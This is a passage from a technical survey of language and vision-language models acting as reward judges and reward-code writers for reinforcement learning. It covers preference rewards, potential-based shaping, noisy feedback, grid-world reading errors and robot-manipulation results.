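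When a model had to write out the next observation, it was right 65% of the time on MiniWob-Hard, 28% on Wordle and never on NetHack. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because a Wordle player doesn't know the hidden word and so can't always predict the colours, and much of what happens in NetHack is random or out of sight.

A judge only has to recognise that an open door is better than a wall, without making such predictions. The reinforcement-learning algorithm finds out by trial and error how to open doors. The judge's preferences also contained a good deal of information about the long run. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there on. Klissarov and colleagues compared the preference-based rewards with the values learned by agents at different stages of training, and found a closer match as the agents improved. For Wordle, they wrote a near-optimal player in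 code, and the rewards correlated almost perfectly with its values. Such rewards make learning easier because they give the agent immediate feedback about consequences that would otherwise take many steps to appear.

The judge's knowledge can also be wrong for the task. In a variant called Eldrow, the researchers changed the meaning of Wordle's colours, and the judge's preferences then correlated very poorly with the true values. It seems to have kept applying the usual rules, much as GPT-3 may have done with the scrambled payoff tables. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the correlation.

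### Sweep-into: a judge that could not read the picture

Even with hints, agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded only 15% of the time on the robot task "sweep-into". To see whether the images were the problem, the researchers measured PaliGemma's perplexity on captions describing them. Perplexity is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. The value was 16.03, which they took as a sign that PaliGemma understood the scenes poorly.

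They then had GPT-4o write captions for images from the task and trained PaliGemma to produce the same captions. A few passes through about 100 images led to a large improvement, and the published chart shows success rates of up to about 70%. The captions described the scene and did not label any image as good or bad. This suggests that PaliGemma mainly had trouble recognizing what had happened in the images, and could judge the task once it recognized this more accurately.

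A judge trained in this way is no longer zero-shot, and it depends on a stronger model's descriptions of images. The method may still be worthwhile, since GPT-4o has to describe only 100 images and the small model answers all the questions during training. PaliGemma also kept its general abilities, with scores falling only slightly on standard tests of image understanding and rising on one test about diagrams. When the researchers instead trained it to control the robot directly, it lost its earlier knowledge whenever its performance improved significantly.

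### Why fixed rewards can collapse

Motif discourages repetition by counting how often each message has appeared. Counting is difficult in many environments, such as those where no two camera images are alike, so Klissarov and colleagues tried discouraging repetition through the judge's prompt instead. They showed the judge pairs of short NetHack sequences instead of single observations, and told it to avoid sequences with repetitions. This worked about as well as counting, but only under two conditions.

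The judge had to see sequences, because a single observation does not show whether an event is a repeat. It also had to keep providing preferences during training, as in ONI. When the researchers collected all the preferences beforehand, performance collapsed, probably because the agent kept changing its behaviour and reached situations that the recorded play did not cover. The agent then seeks out situations where the learned reward model overestimates the reward. Motif also fixes its reward before training, but it worked, so a fixed reward is mainly dangerous when nothing else limits repetition.

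Both conditions increase the computation required. Sequences repeat far less often than single messages, so stored answers can rarely be reused, and judgments that depend on the agent's progress cannot all be made before training.

Some goals rule out rewards based on a single observation altogether. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, demonstrated this with an agent that should move clockwise around a ring. Number the positions from 1 to $n$. If every clockwise step is to increase a score $r$, then

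$$r(1) < r(2) < \dots < r(n) < r(1)$$

which is impossible. Their agents failed with a score for each position, but learned the task with a reward for the change from one position to the next.

Updating the reward during training also has a drawback, because the agent learns from a reward that keeps changing. When Chen and colleagues applied their single-state reward model to the same expert demonstration after 512,000 and after 942,000 training steps, the scores differed substantially. Their method adds a second reward for whether the latest observation is better than an earlier one, and trains both reward models from the same preference labels. The second reward changed much less.

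### Newer judges on the same tasks

For the 2025 version, Klissarov and colleagues repeated the preference experiments with two other open-weight models. On the three text environments, Qwen 2.5 performed about as well as Llama 3. On the robot tasks, Llama 3.2-V did significantly better than PaliGemma, so the judge model caused at least part of the earlier failure.

Chen and colleagues measured how often various models picked the better of two images on the same three tasks, with 100 questions for each:

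| Judge | Soccer | Sweep-into | Drawer-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% | 52% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Gemma's score is exactly what a model would get by always choosing the same position, since each answer was correct for half of the questions. Comparisons can therefore fail completely too. With preferences from a vision-language model, agents solved all three tasks, including sweep-into, in every test episode. The test was lenient, with three random seeds and five episodes for the best version of each agent. The judges in the table are also small or dated by the standards of late 2026.

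Results on these tasks vary between laboratories. *RL-VLM-F* introduced the three tasks to test image preferences. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reran the *RL-VLM-F* method with Gemini 1.5 Pro and obtained similar success on sweep-into and drawer-open but less on soccer. The embedding methods did better than *RL-VLM-F* had reported.

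A judge can also rank several images at once. Katkuri (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained reward models on such rankings with the Plackett–Luce formula, which extends the one for pairs. For three images with rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the predicted chance of the order 1, 2, 3 is

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}} \times \frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

The first factor is the chance that image 1 is best, and the second is the chance that image 2 beats image 3. On MetaWorld tasks, policies trained on rankings did as well as those trained on pairs. A ranking of four images gives the results of six pairwise comparisons, so it could save calls if the judge ranks accurately.

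Klissarov and colleagues did not repeat the direct-score experiments with the newer models, so the gap on NetHack was measured only with Llama 3. A stronger model might narrow it.

### Reward code: a few calls, many training runs

Reward code avoids the judge's running costs altogether, because the model writes its program before training. For opening a drawer, the program might use

$$r = -\lVert h - d \rVert + 5x$$

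where $h$ is the position of the robot's hand, $d$ is the position of the handle and $x$ is how far the drawer is open. The first term draws the hand towards the handle, and the second pays for opening the drawer.

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward programs from a goal in words and a Python-style description of the environment, which listed the robot, the objects and their properties. Running each program and returning any error messages to GPT-4 cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. Agents trained with the generated rewards matched or beat those trained with expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

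Code that runs without errors can still reward the wrong thing. When Xie and colleagues asked for a four-legged robot to lie down, they didn't specify which way up. A user watched a video of the result and replied that the torso should be the other way round, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward. When the task was to stack one cube on another, such feedback between training runs raised success from zero to almost 100% in fewer than three rounds. The gain was smaller when the first version of the code was poor.

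Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) automated these corrections in *Eureka*. GPT-4 writes a batch of reward programs, each one trains an agent, and GPT-4 uses the results to improve the code. Ma and colleagues tested this on 29 tasks with ten simulated robots, including complex tasks for two robot hands.

Generating reward code takes very few model calls, but every candidate program needs its own training run. In a later comparison, *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran Eureka with DeepSeek-V3.2, using 16 programs per batch and four rounds of improvement. That made 80 programs in all, about one ten-thousandth of the number of messages ONI's judge processed (810,000), but each round of improvement took about an hour on eight data-centre GPUs. Training the agents takes most of the compute for reward code, while querying the model can take most of it for a judge.

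### Programs that reward the wrong thing

Yang and colleagues wanted usable code without those extra rounds. Without feedback, DeepSeek often included reward terms that sounded relevant but misled the agent. In one task, a pair of robot hands had to open scissors, and DeepSeek's code rewarded the agent for having the scissors open. The agent held them slightly open and collected the reward without finishing the task. On two of the hardest tasks, code written in one attempt led to success rates near zero.

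To fix this, they first estimated which reward terms affect success by training agents on 14 tasks with many different weightings of the terms. DeepSeek then received the resulting list with each new task and gave misleading terms a weight of zero. On two unseen tasks, catching objects and lifting a pot, success reached 92% and 87% without any further rounds. The method still needs many training runs, but their results can be reused across similar tasks.

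Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, changed what the program computes. GPT-4o splits the task into subtasks and writes a function $\Phi(s)$ that measures overall progress in state $s$. The agent's reward is the change in progress, plus a bonus for completing the task:

$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \text{bonus}$$

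If progress itself were the reward, an agent that stopped at a progress of 0.8 and stayed there for 500 steps would collect 400 points without finishing the task. With the formula above and a $\gamma$ of 0.99, it would lose 0.008 points at each step. When Zhang and colleagues used progress directly as the reward, the agents' rewards kept rising while their success rate fell.

Rewarding changes in $\Phi$ this way provably leaves the best policy the same as with the completion bonus alone, even if $\Phi$ is misleading, though a bad $\Phi$ can still slow learning. On two hard tasks, pulling an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, the method succeeded nearly every time. The methods it was compared with, including Text2Reward, succeeded less than 15% of the time.

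### What a program has to be able to read

How much reward code depends on its inputs is clearest in an appendix by Klissarov and colleagues, with these success rates on MetaWorld:

| Source of the reward | What it reads | Extra help | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o | images | none | 0% |
| Code by GPT-4o | images | expert demonstration | 79% |
| Code by Llama 3 70B | robot's state variables | none | 0% |
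| Code by Llama 3 70B | robot's state variables | knowledge of the environment's functions | 10% |
| Code by GPT-4o | robot's state variables | none | 5% |
| Code by GPT-4o | robot's state variables | knowledge of the environment's functions | 76% |
| Preferences from PaliGemma | images | not stated | 72% |

Good code required both a strong model and information about the environment that a user may not have. PaliGemma's 72% may be partly due to its training on captions, so the last row may not be a zero-shot result.

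Outside a simulator, someone also has to supply the variables. When Xie and colleagues moved two of their trained policies to a real robot arm, they used a depth camera and an image-segmentation model to estimate the cubes' positions. Even in simulation, one position per object may not be enough. An earlier method that described each object by one point could not handle an office chair, whereas Text2Reward could use a cloud of points covering the chair's surface.

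Environments made of discrete objects suit code much better. In *OCALM*, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) gave a language model lists of the objects in four Atari games, with their positions and sizes. The reward program it wrote for Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, gives 1 point for reaching the other side, a little for progress and −1 for hitting a car. Agents trained with the model's programs were competitive with agents trained on the game's own score in Freeway and Seaquest, but not in Pong. People can read and check such a program, which is not possible with a learned reward model. When a simpler prompt produced a Freeway program that did not work, Kaufmann and colleagues traced the problem to a line that failed to identify the player's chicken.

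Code is much less useful when no variable measures the goal. Some of Kwon and colleagues' users, for example, wanted a negotiator to be polite, which a language model can judge without a further definition. Code is better for a goal such as reaching a square on a grid, because it compares two pairs of coordinates and is right every time, while a language model has to work out from text where the agent is.

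## Grid worlds: errors in reading symbolic states

A language model can misread a grid world even when a program has written out the state exactly, without the errors that a blurred image or an incomplete caption would introduce. GPT-3 misjudged the scrambled tables even though its prompt contained every payoff, and a grid is harder to read than a table because more of its meaning depends on the symbols' relative positions.

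### One step towards the door

Suppose a judge receives these two views of a small grid, from just before and after the agent's latest action. The agent is `@`, the key is `(`, the locked door is `+` and the goal is `>`. Dots are floor and lines are walls.

```
Before             After
- - - - - - -      - - - - - - -
| . . | . . |      | . . | . . |
| @ . + . > |      | . @ + . > |
| ( . | . . |      | ( . | . . |
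- - - - - - -      - - - - - - -
```

Moving one square to the right set the agent back, even though it ended up next to the door and closer to the goal. The door is locked and the key is still on the floor, so the agent has to fetch the key first, and the key is now two moves away instead of one. If the key had been one square further right, the same move would have helped.

The text states none of this, so the judge has to find the agent in both grids, work out that it isn't carrying the key, apply the rule that a locked door needs one, and count squares. It also receives each grid as one long string. The key is directly below the agent's first position but comes 14 characters later in the string, so the judge has to keep track of the columns to identify the two as neighbours. Whether the agent has picked up the key is an easier question, since the judge only has to check whether the `(`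 has gone.

### 256 steps in MiniHack

*Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) tested this easier kind of question. The task came from MiniHack, a set of small environments built from NetHack. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. The researchers collected 256 single steps from random play, balanced so that about a third picked up the key, a third unlocked the door and a third did neither. A person labelled every step from the same prompts the models received.

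Each prompt explained the symbols, said the task was to win the game, and showed the grid before and after the step. In one condition the prompt also listed two subgoals, picking up the key and opening the door, while in the other the model had to come up with its own. The grid was either the full game screen (21 rows of 79 characters) or a nine-by-nine crop around the agent. All the judges were open-weight models that fit on a single A100, used zero-shot.

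| Judge | View | Subgoals | Successes recognised (of 171) | False positives (of 85) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | crop | given | 132 | 37 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | crop | given | 77 | 3 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | full screen | given | 85 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | full screen | its own | 165 | 66 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | crop | its own | 159 | 52 | 0.75 |
| Always "yes" | any | any | 171 | 85 | 0.67 |

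Pignatelli and colleagues concluded that the models were generally effective at recognising completed subgoals. They compared the models with a random baseline of 0.33, but two thirds of the steps were successes, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have been right 67% of the time. They ranked the models by F1, which accounts for both missed successes and false positives. The same judge would have scored 0.80, while no model that received the subgoals scored above 0.78 in the main experiments.

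The balanced sample also makes the judges' "yes" answers look more reliable than they would be during training, when very few steps achieve a subgoal. If one step in 100 did, about 98% of Mixtral's "yes" answers would be wrong at the error rates in the first row. For Llama 3 70B with the full screen and the given subgoals, about 88% would be wrong, even though it made only three false positives in the test.

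Some of the difficulty comes from ambiguous symbols. In the prompt's list, `|` can stand for either a wall or an open door, so the judge can't tell the two apart from the symbol alone. The game's messages help with the key by naming it when the agent picks it up, but in the published example of unlocking the door, the message is "Never mind." Formatting also had a large effect. Pignatelli and colleagues put a space between neighbouring cells so that the model would process each cell separately. On the full screen, Llama 3 70B recognised 85 of the 171 successes with the spaces and only 15 without them. On the cropped view, it did slightly better without the spaces.

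The published answers include plain misreadings. The agent moves one square at a time, but three models described the same step in incompatible ways. One described a move north, another a move north and then east, and the third a crossing from the bottom left corner of the room to the bottom right.

When models chose their own subgoals, many of the false positives were disagreements about what counts as progress. Llama 3 70B listed "avoid obstacles" as a subgoal and marked it as achieved because the agent hadn't walked into a wall. Pignatelli and colleagues acknowledge that comparing such answers with a person's subgoals can be unfair. But if "avoid obstacles" were used as a reward, the agent would be rewarded for wandering around an empty room. The researchers did not train an agent on any of these judgments, so it is unknown how much the errors would harm learning.

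*LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* did train agents, on a similar key-and-door task, DoorKey. The prompt listed the objects in view, so Llama 3.2 didn't have to read a grid, and the model rated from 0 to 10 how much the new state helped. The researchers added these ratings to a reward for novelty and trained three agents. Two learned moderately well and one failed almost completely. The best agent in the experiment used the novelty reward alone, but three runs are too few to show whether the ratings helped. Even if the ratings were accurate, an agent could collect the same high rating at every step by standing still with the goal in view.

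### Paying for the change in score

The progress functions that GPT-4o wrote for robot tasks avoided this problem by rewarding changes in progress. They were a case of potential-based shaping. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be any estimate of how promising state $s$ is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the environment's own reward plus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this formula and traced some well-known failures of extra rewards to rewards that lacked its form. To see why it works, add up the shaping rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, discounted as usual:

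$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential of the final state is set to 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change.

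Suppose the shortest solution takes three actions: pick up the key, open the door and step onto the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a useless corner lies one step from the start. A bad judge assigns potentials of 0.2 to the start, 0.1 to holding the key, 0.5 to the open door and 0.9 to the corner. The goal ends the episode, so its potential is 0.

| What the agent does | True return | Return with scores added directly | Return with shaping |
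|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door, goal | 0.81 | 1.36 | 0.61 |
| Corner, back to the start, then key, door, goal | 0.66 | 2.18 | 0.46 |
| Corner, and stays there forever | 0 | 9.00 | −0.20 |

If the scores are added directly, the agent should go to the corner and stay there. With shaping, the agent gains 0.61 for entering the corner, but loses 0.72 for leaving it and 0.09 for each step it waits there. All three returns are then exactly 0.20 below their true values, so their order is correct again even though the judge rated the corner above everything else.

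The final potential also has to be 0 when an episode times out. Otherwise, with a $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, an agent that finished in the corner would keep a bonus of about 0.33.

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how long the agent takes to find it. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several standard algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as adding the potentials to the agent's initial estimates of each action's return. A bad judge therefore gives the agent bad initial estimates, which it has to correct through experience. In a large environment, this could take impractically long.

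Even when a language model judges states well, the shaping reward can mislead the agent at first. If the potential rises from 0.50 to 0.54, the agent has made progress, but with a $\gamma$ of 0.9 the shaping reward is −0.014. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to every potential can make shaping more effective without changing the ranking of states. For example, adding 1 lowers the shaping reward by 0.1 at every step before the last, and subtracting 1 raises it by the same amount. How well a given shift works depends on the agent's initial estimates and the environment's rewards.

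Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply the guarantee to direct scores from a language model. In a three-state example, the best policy stayed the same even with potentials up to 20 times as large as the reward. But in their full system, a language model also sets subgoals, and the potential depends on the current subgoal. When the subgoal changes mid-episode, the published formula uses the old subgoal for one step and the new one for the next, so the potentials no longer cancel. A badly scored subgoal could then change the best policy. Using the new subgoal in the term for the new state would restore the cancellation. The three-state example did not test for this problem because it had no subgoals.

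### Rankings that change from one answer to the next

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, used differences between states' scores to deal with unreliable judgments from a language model. They sampled pairs of consecutive states and asked the model whether the second was an improvement. The prompts described the states in words and included worked examples, so the judging was few-shot. A small network then learned a score $\sigma(s)$ for each state from these rankings with the Bradley–Terry formula.

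In three grid worlds, with no locked door, one, and two, the researchers knew the correct rankings and could count the errors:

| Judge | No lock | One lock | Two locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69% | 54% | 58% |

With rankings from GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B, agents that received the change in score as their reward learned faster than agents that received the score itself. With rankings from Mixtral or Llama 3 8B, neither kind of agent learned the tasks with locks. Averaging over many rankings made the learned scores more accurate than the language model's individual rankings. For Mixtral, accuracy rose from 76% to 89% without locks, but only from 60% to 66% with two locks. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

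The remedy was to ask about each pair several times. If the judge prefers state $a$ to state $b$ in a share $p$ of its answers, the training loss for that pair is lowest when

$$\sigma(a) - \sigma(b) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The difference is 1.39 when four out of five answers favour $a$, 0.41 when only three do, and 0 for an even split. The reward for a step is the difference between two scores, so a step that the judge can't rank consistently gets almost no reward. If the judge answers only once, $p$ is always 0 or 1, so a guess affects the scores as much as a confident answer.

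Lin and colleagues tested the effect of collecting several rankings per pair, using artificial rankings that were right only 60% of the time. With ten answers per pair, agents improved from a return of about zero to nearly the best possible. Majority voting explains much of this improvement. Ten independent answers, each right with a probability of 0.6, produce a wrong majority only 17% of the time and a tie 20% of the time. With real rankings from Mixtral, agents also learned faster and earned higher rewards when the model was asked five times instead of once.

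Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps only if its errors vary. If it misreads a grid the same way ten times, it gives ten identical wrong answers, and the network treats them as certain. The errors in the artificial test were random. For the real test, the researchers chose Mixtral because its rankings were the least consistent, so the method seemed most likely to help.

The number of queries was modest because the judge answered them all before training began. Each grid world took 2,500 to 6,000 queries with one answer per question. Five answers per question would have required up to 30,000 per grid world, far fewer than the 810,000 messages that ONI's judge labelled in a NetHack run.

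The reward in these experiments was $\sigma(s') - \sigma(s)$, without the discount factor, and the agent received no reward from the environment. It therefore lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, as a little algebra shows:

$$\sigma(s') - \sigma(s) = \big(\gamma\,\sigma(s') - \sigma(s)\big) + (1-\gamma)\,\sigma(s')$$

The part in brackets is proper shaping and can't change the best policy. The remainder is the judge's score on a smaller scale, and it alone determines which policy is best. In the corner example, if the judge gives the goal a score of 1, going for the key, the door and the goal earns 0.665, while going to the corner and staying there earns 0.7, so the agent should choose the corner. Lin and colleagues reduced this risk in most tasks by subtracting a small penalty at every step, which lowers the return from waiting. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*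 shows that the risk is general, since any extra reward without the potential-based form may lead to a worse policy unless something more is known about the environment.

### The same method with images

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) restored the discount factor, set the final potential to 0 and kept the environment's reward for completing the task. It used seven tasks for simulated robot arms, such as pressing a button or opening a microwave. Small vision-language models compared pairs of camera images, and a network learned the potential from their answers. Müller and Kudenko capped the potential at 0.9, below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal, so that the last step would still give a positive reward.

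Both models judged the images poorly. On four of the tasks, Ovis2 (16 billion parameters) was right in 48% to 59% of its comparisons. It chose the second image 81% to 94% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders. On the other three tasks, Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) was right 60% to 75% of the time. Because the training pairs came in random order, a bias toward the second image mostly produced contradictory labels that brought scores closer together, much like the inconsistent answers in the grid worlds.

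On all seven tasks, agents with this shaping learned faster than agents with only the sparse reward, though only slightly faster where the judge was no better than chance. When the researchers instead added the learned score directly to the sparse reward, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

Müller and Kudenko also ran a door-opening task with the judge replaced by a program whose accuracy they could set. Labels that were right 60% of the time were enough to speed up learning. When every label was wrong, agents did worse at first but still learned the task and eventually overtook agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misleading rewards can make exploration more efficient. If so, some of the improvement in the other experiments may not have come from the judge's knowledge.

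### Tracking a grid over many moves

The models used as grid-world judges in 2024 are now old, and later tests give a better idea of how well models read symbolic states. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could work out a final position from a starting coordinate and a list of moves up, down, left and right. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, made no errors on sequences of up to 29 moves, but o1-mini and GPT-4o became less accurate as the sequences grew longer.

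*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) set a much harder task. Each model received a grid of about 250 cells as a list of coordinates and values, the rules for changing it, and a sequence of events. It then had to write out the complete final grid without tools. Some events moved objects until they hit an obstacle, and others grew or recoloured connected regions. The best of the six models, GPT-5.6 Sol, got the whole grid right 95% of the time after one event but only 13% after 64. All six could copy the starting grid almost perfectly, so the answer format didn't cause the errors.

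An answer fails this test if even one cell is wrong. After 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol still had 82% of cells right on average, compared with 51% for copying the starting grid. The number of wrong cells in a failed answer can vary greatly between models. After eight events, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 got similar numbers of grids completely right, but on grids that both got wrong, the median number of wrong cells was 14 for Kimi and 67 for MiniMax.

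These benchmarks test state tracking, not reward judgments. A judge seldom needs all 250 cells, and it usually receives the state after each step rather than calculating it. The scores after one event are therefore the most relevant, and they suggest that a strong current model would make far fewer errors on MiniHack steps than the models of 2024 did. This is uncertain because Grid-Bench supplies coordinates, while a MiniHack judge has to find positions in rows of characters. The judge also needs more than the position to tell whether a step helped, since that may depend on a route around several walls.

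The drop over longer sequences matters when a judge receives only the starting state and a list of actions, because it must then reconstruct every later state itself. A prompt for a long episode should therefore include the intermediate states. Yao and colleagues also tested this easier case by giving models the full record of states and asking for the state at a particular step. o1 was again the most consistent, while GPT-4o and o1-mini were less reliable even though the answer was in the prompt.

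Accuracy is also expensive. Grid-Bench allowed up to 128,000 tokens per grid for reasoning and answer, and using all of them would cost about $3.50 at Gemini 4 Neon's price. A cheap model is more practical for thousands of questions, but GPT-5.4 Mini got only 29 of 64 two-dimensional grids right after a single event, compared with 62 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the environment can check for itself

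Finding a key on a grid doesn't require a language model. The program that runs the environment already stores where the agent is and what it carries, so one line of code can check whether it has the key, and a standard search can find the shortest route to the goal. Lin and colleagues could measure the language models' errors only because they had a program that ranked the states correctly. They also trained agents on that program's rankings to set an upper bound for the language models.

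Code can also extract facts from the symbolic states, so that the language model only has to judge them. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Preferences*, used hand-written rules to reduce each episode of a key-and-door task to three facts: whether the agent succeeded, how many steps it took and how often it dropped the key. A language model compared these summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on its choices. Agents trained on that reward needed about 50,000 training steps, less than half as many as with the original reward. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt asking for exactly three drops of the key, the agents learned to do that as well. The method still required someone to decide beforehand that the rules should count drops.

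Reward code written by a language model can go wrong even on a grid. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for several grid tasks. On a five-by-five version of DoorKey, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time without the model's code and 85.3% of the time with code from a single attempt. On a harder eight-by-eight version, success rose from 2.3% with the sparse reward to 97.6% with code that the model had revised after short trial runs. The code could read the agent's position and what it was carrying. Common faults were misunderstandings of the variables and bonuses that added up without the agent finishing the task. Removing the written descriptions of events made no difference on the eight-by-eight task, so the text added nothing there beyond what the variables provided.

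The environment's code can't check whether a goal has been reached if none of its variables correspond to that goal. Hounwanou and colleagues had this problem even on a small DoorKey grid, where a language model worded the subgoals in ways that the program for detecting their completion didn't recognise. A programmer can write a check for "pick up the key" in advance, but not for every phrase a model might produce. In a separate test on 20 grid tasks, plans by Qwen 2.5 14B covered 55% of the subgoals that people had written, and each plan contained about five subgoals that matched none of the human-written ones.

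Code is also of little use when the goal is a matter of judgment, such as the politeness some users wanted from a negotiator, or when the environment's internal state is inaccessible, as in commercial software that shows the agent only a screen.

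## Robot manipulation: judging from text descriptions and from images

A simulator for a robot arm stores the coordinates of every object. Chu, Zhao and colleagues turned these coordinates into sentences so that a language model could judge a robot's individual moves. They described their system, Lafite-RL, in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models* (2023). It trained a simulated arm to push buttons and take an umbrella out of a stand. The environment itself rewards the arm only when it completes the task.

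### A verdict on every fourth move

The researchers wrote a program by hand to generate the description. The description gives the coordinates of the gripper and the objects, whether the gripper is open, whether its sensor detects an object, whether it is holding one, and how all this has changed since the previous state.

The language model then answers two prompts. The first contains the task, the description and one tool, a function that returns the distance between two named objects. The model replies by requesting the distances it needs. The second prompt adds those distances, and the model answers "good move" or "bad move" with an explanation. To decide, it first has to work out which phase the task is in, because the same movement can be right in one phase and wrong in another. For example, moving up and away from the stand is a mistake before the gripper holds the umbrella but progress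 afterwards.

A few lines of code search the answer for either phrase and add the result to the environment's own reward:

$$r_t = r_{\text{env}} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a good move} \\ -1 & \text{for a bad move} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The robot arm earns 100 points for completing the task. An episode lasts at most 100 steps and the model judges every fourth one, so an arm that never finished would earn only 25 points even if every judgment were positive. Wrong judgments can therefore slow learning, but they can't make stalling score higher than finishing.

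The judge was Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023. After 200,000 training steps, Chu and colleagues tested the agents without the judge:

| Task | With the judge's feedback | Environment's reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Push buttons | 70.3% | 41.6% |
| Take out the umbrella | 68.7% | 26.1% |

The trained agents were also faster, needing about 50 steps per episode by the end of training, compared with about 80 for the others. The results come from three random seeds and two tasks.

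Each run used 50,000 verdicts, which would take 100,000 calls to the model if every verdict needed both prompts. Because the calls were slow, the researchers queried the model only at every fourth step. They suggested that an agent could learn to request feedback when it would be most useful.

As with the key on the grid, this task may not have needed a language model, since one line of code could reward the arm for moving closer to the umbrella. Chu and colleagues compared their agents only with agents that received no extra reward. They also point out that a real robot may not have access to the objects' coordinates.

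### Comparing stretches of movement

In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) also described a robot's movements as coordinates, but had GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of trajectories instead of grading single moves. They trained a reward model to reproduce its answers, and the agent received no reward from the environment.

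At first, the model's preference labels matched the true reward's only 58.2% of the time. Many pairs were hard to rank because, early in training, the arm might drift upwards in one and backwards in the other, without getting near the button in either.

The researchers then asked about every pair twice, in both orders, and dropped it if the answers disagreed. Accuracy rose to 64.8%. That is close to what chance would produce. If two answers are independent and each is right with probability 0.582, the share of correct labels among the pairs where they agree is

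$$\frac{0.582^2}{0.582^2 + 0.418^2} \approx 0.66$$

and about half of all pairs drop out. The remedy therefore doubles the number of calls and halves the number of labels.

A second remedy helped more. GPT-4o-mini also wrote an imaginary trajectory, a list of coordinates that would achieve the goal better than the preferred trajectory. The method added these two trajectories to the training data as a pair, with the imaginary one labeled as better. Accuracy on the real pairs rose to 72.3% with the same question, because the agent had improved and its trajectories differed more clearly. On several MetaWorld tasks, the method performed about as well as or better than training on labels computed from the true reward.

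### From coordinates to pictures

A vision-language model uses camera images instead of hand-written descriptions. Someone still has to choose the viewpoint and the number of frames, and the model has to infer from the images whether the gripper is holding anything. Image interpretation can fail badly, as it did when PaliGemma could not read the sweep-into images.

The early work mostly used embeddings. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. If $g$ is the goal sentence and $o_s$ the camera image of state $s$, the reward is the cosine similarity

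$$r(s) = \frac{E_{\text{text}}(g) \cdot E_{\text{image}}(o_s)}{\lVert E_{\text{text}}(g) \rVert \, \lVert E_{\text{image}}(o_s) \rVert}$$

The goal needs encoding only once, so each step costs one pass through the image network.

The researchers trained a simulated humanoid to hold eight poses, each from a single sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One researcher graded the test episodes, counting an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The robot succeeded in every episode at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. CLIP probably couldn't distinguish crossed arms from merely standing, because the two poses look much alike. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible for this humanoid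 because its feet are round.

The method was sensitive to how the scene looked. In the simulator's original colours, the humanoid knelt in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest public CLIP model, and its success rate with three smaller ones was zero. The method scored one image at a time, so it could not reward a sequence of events.

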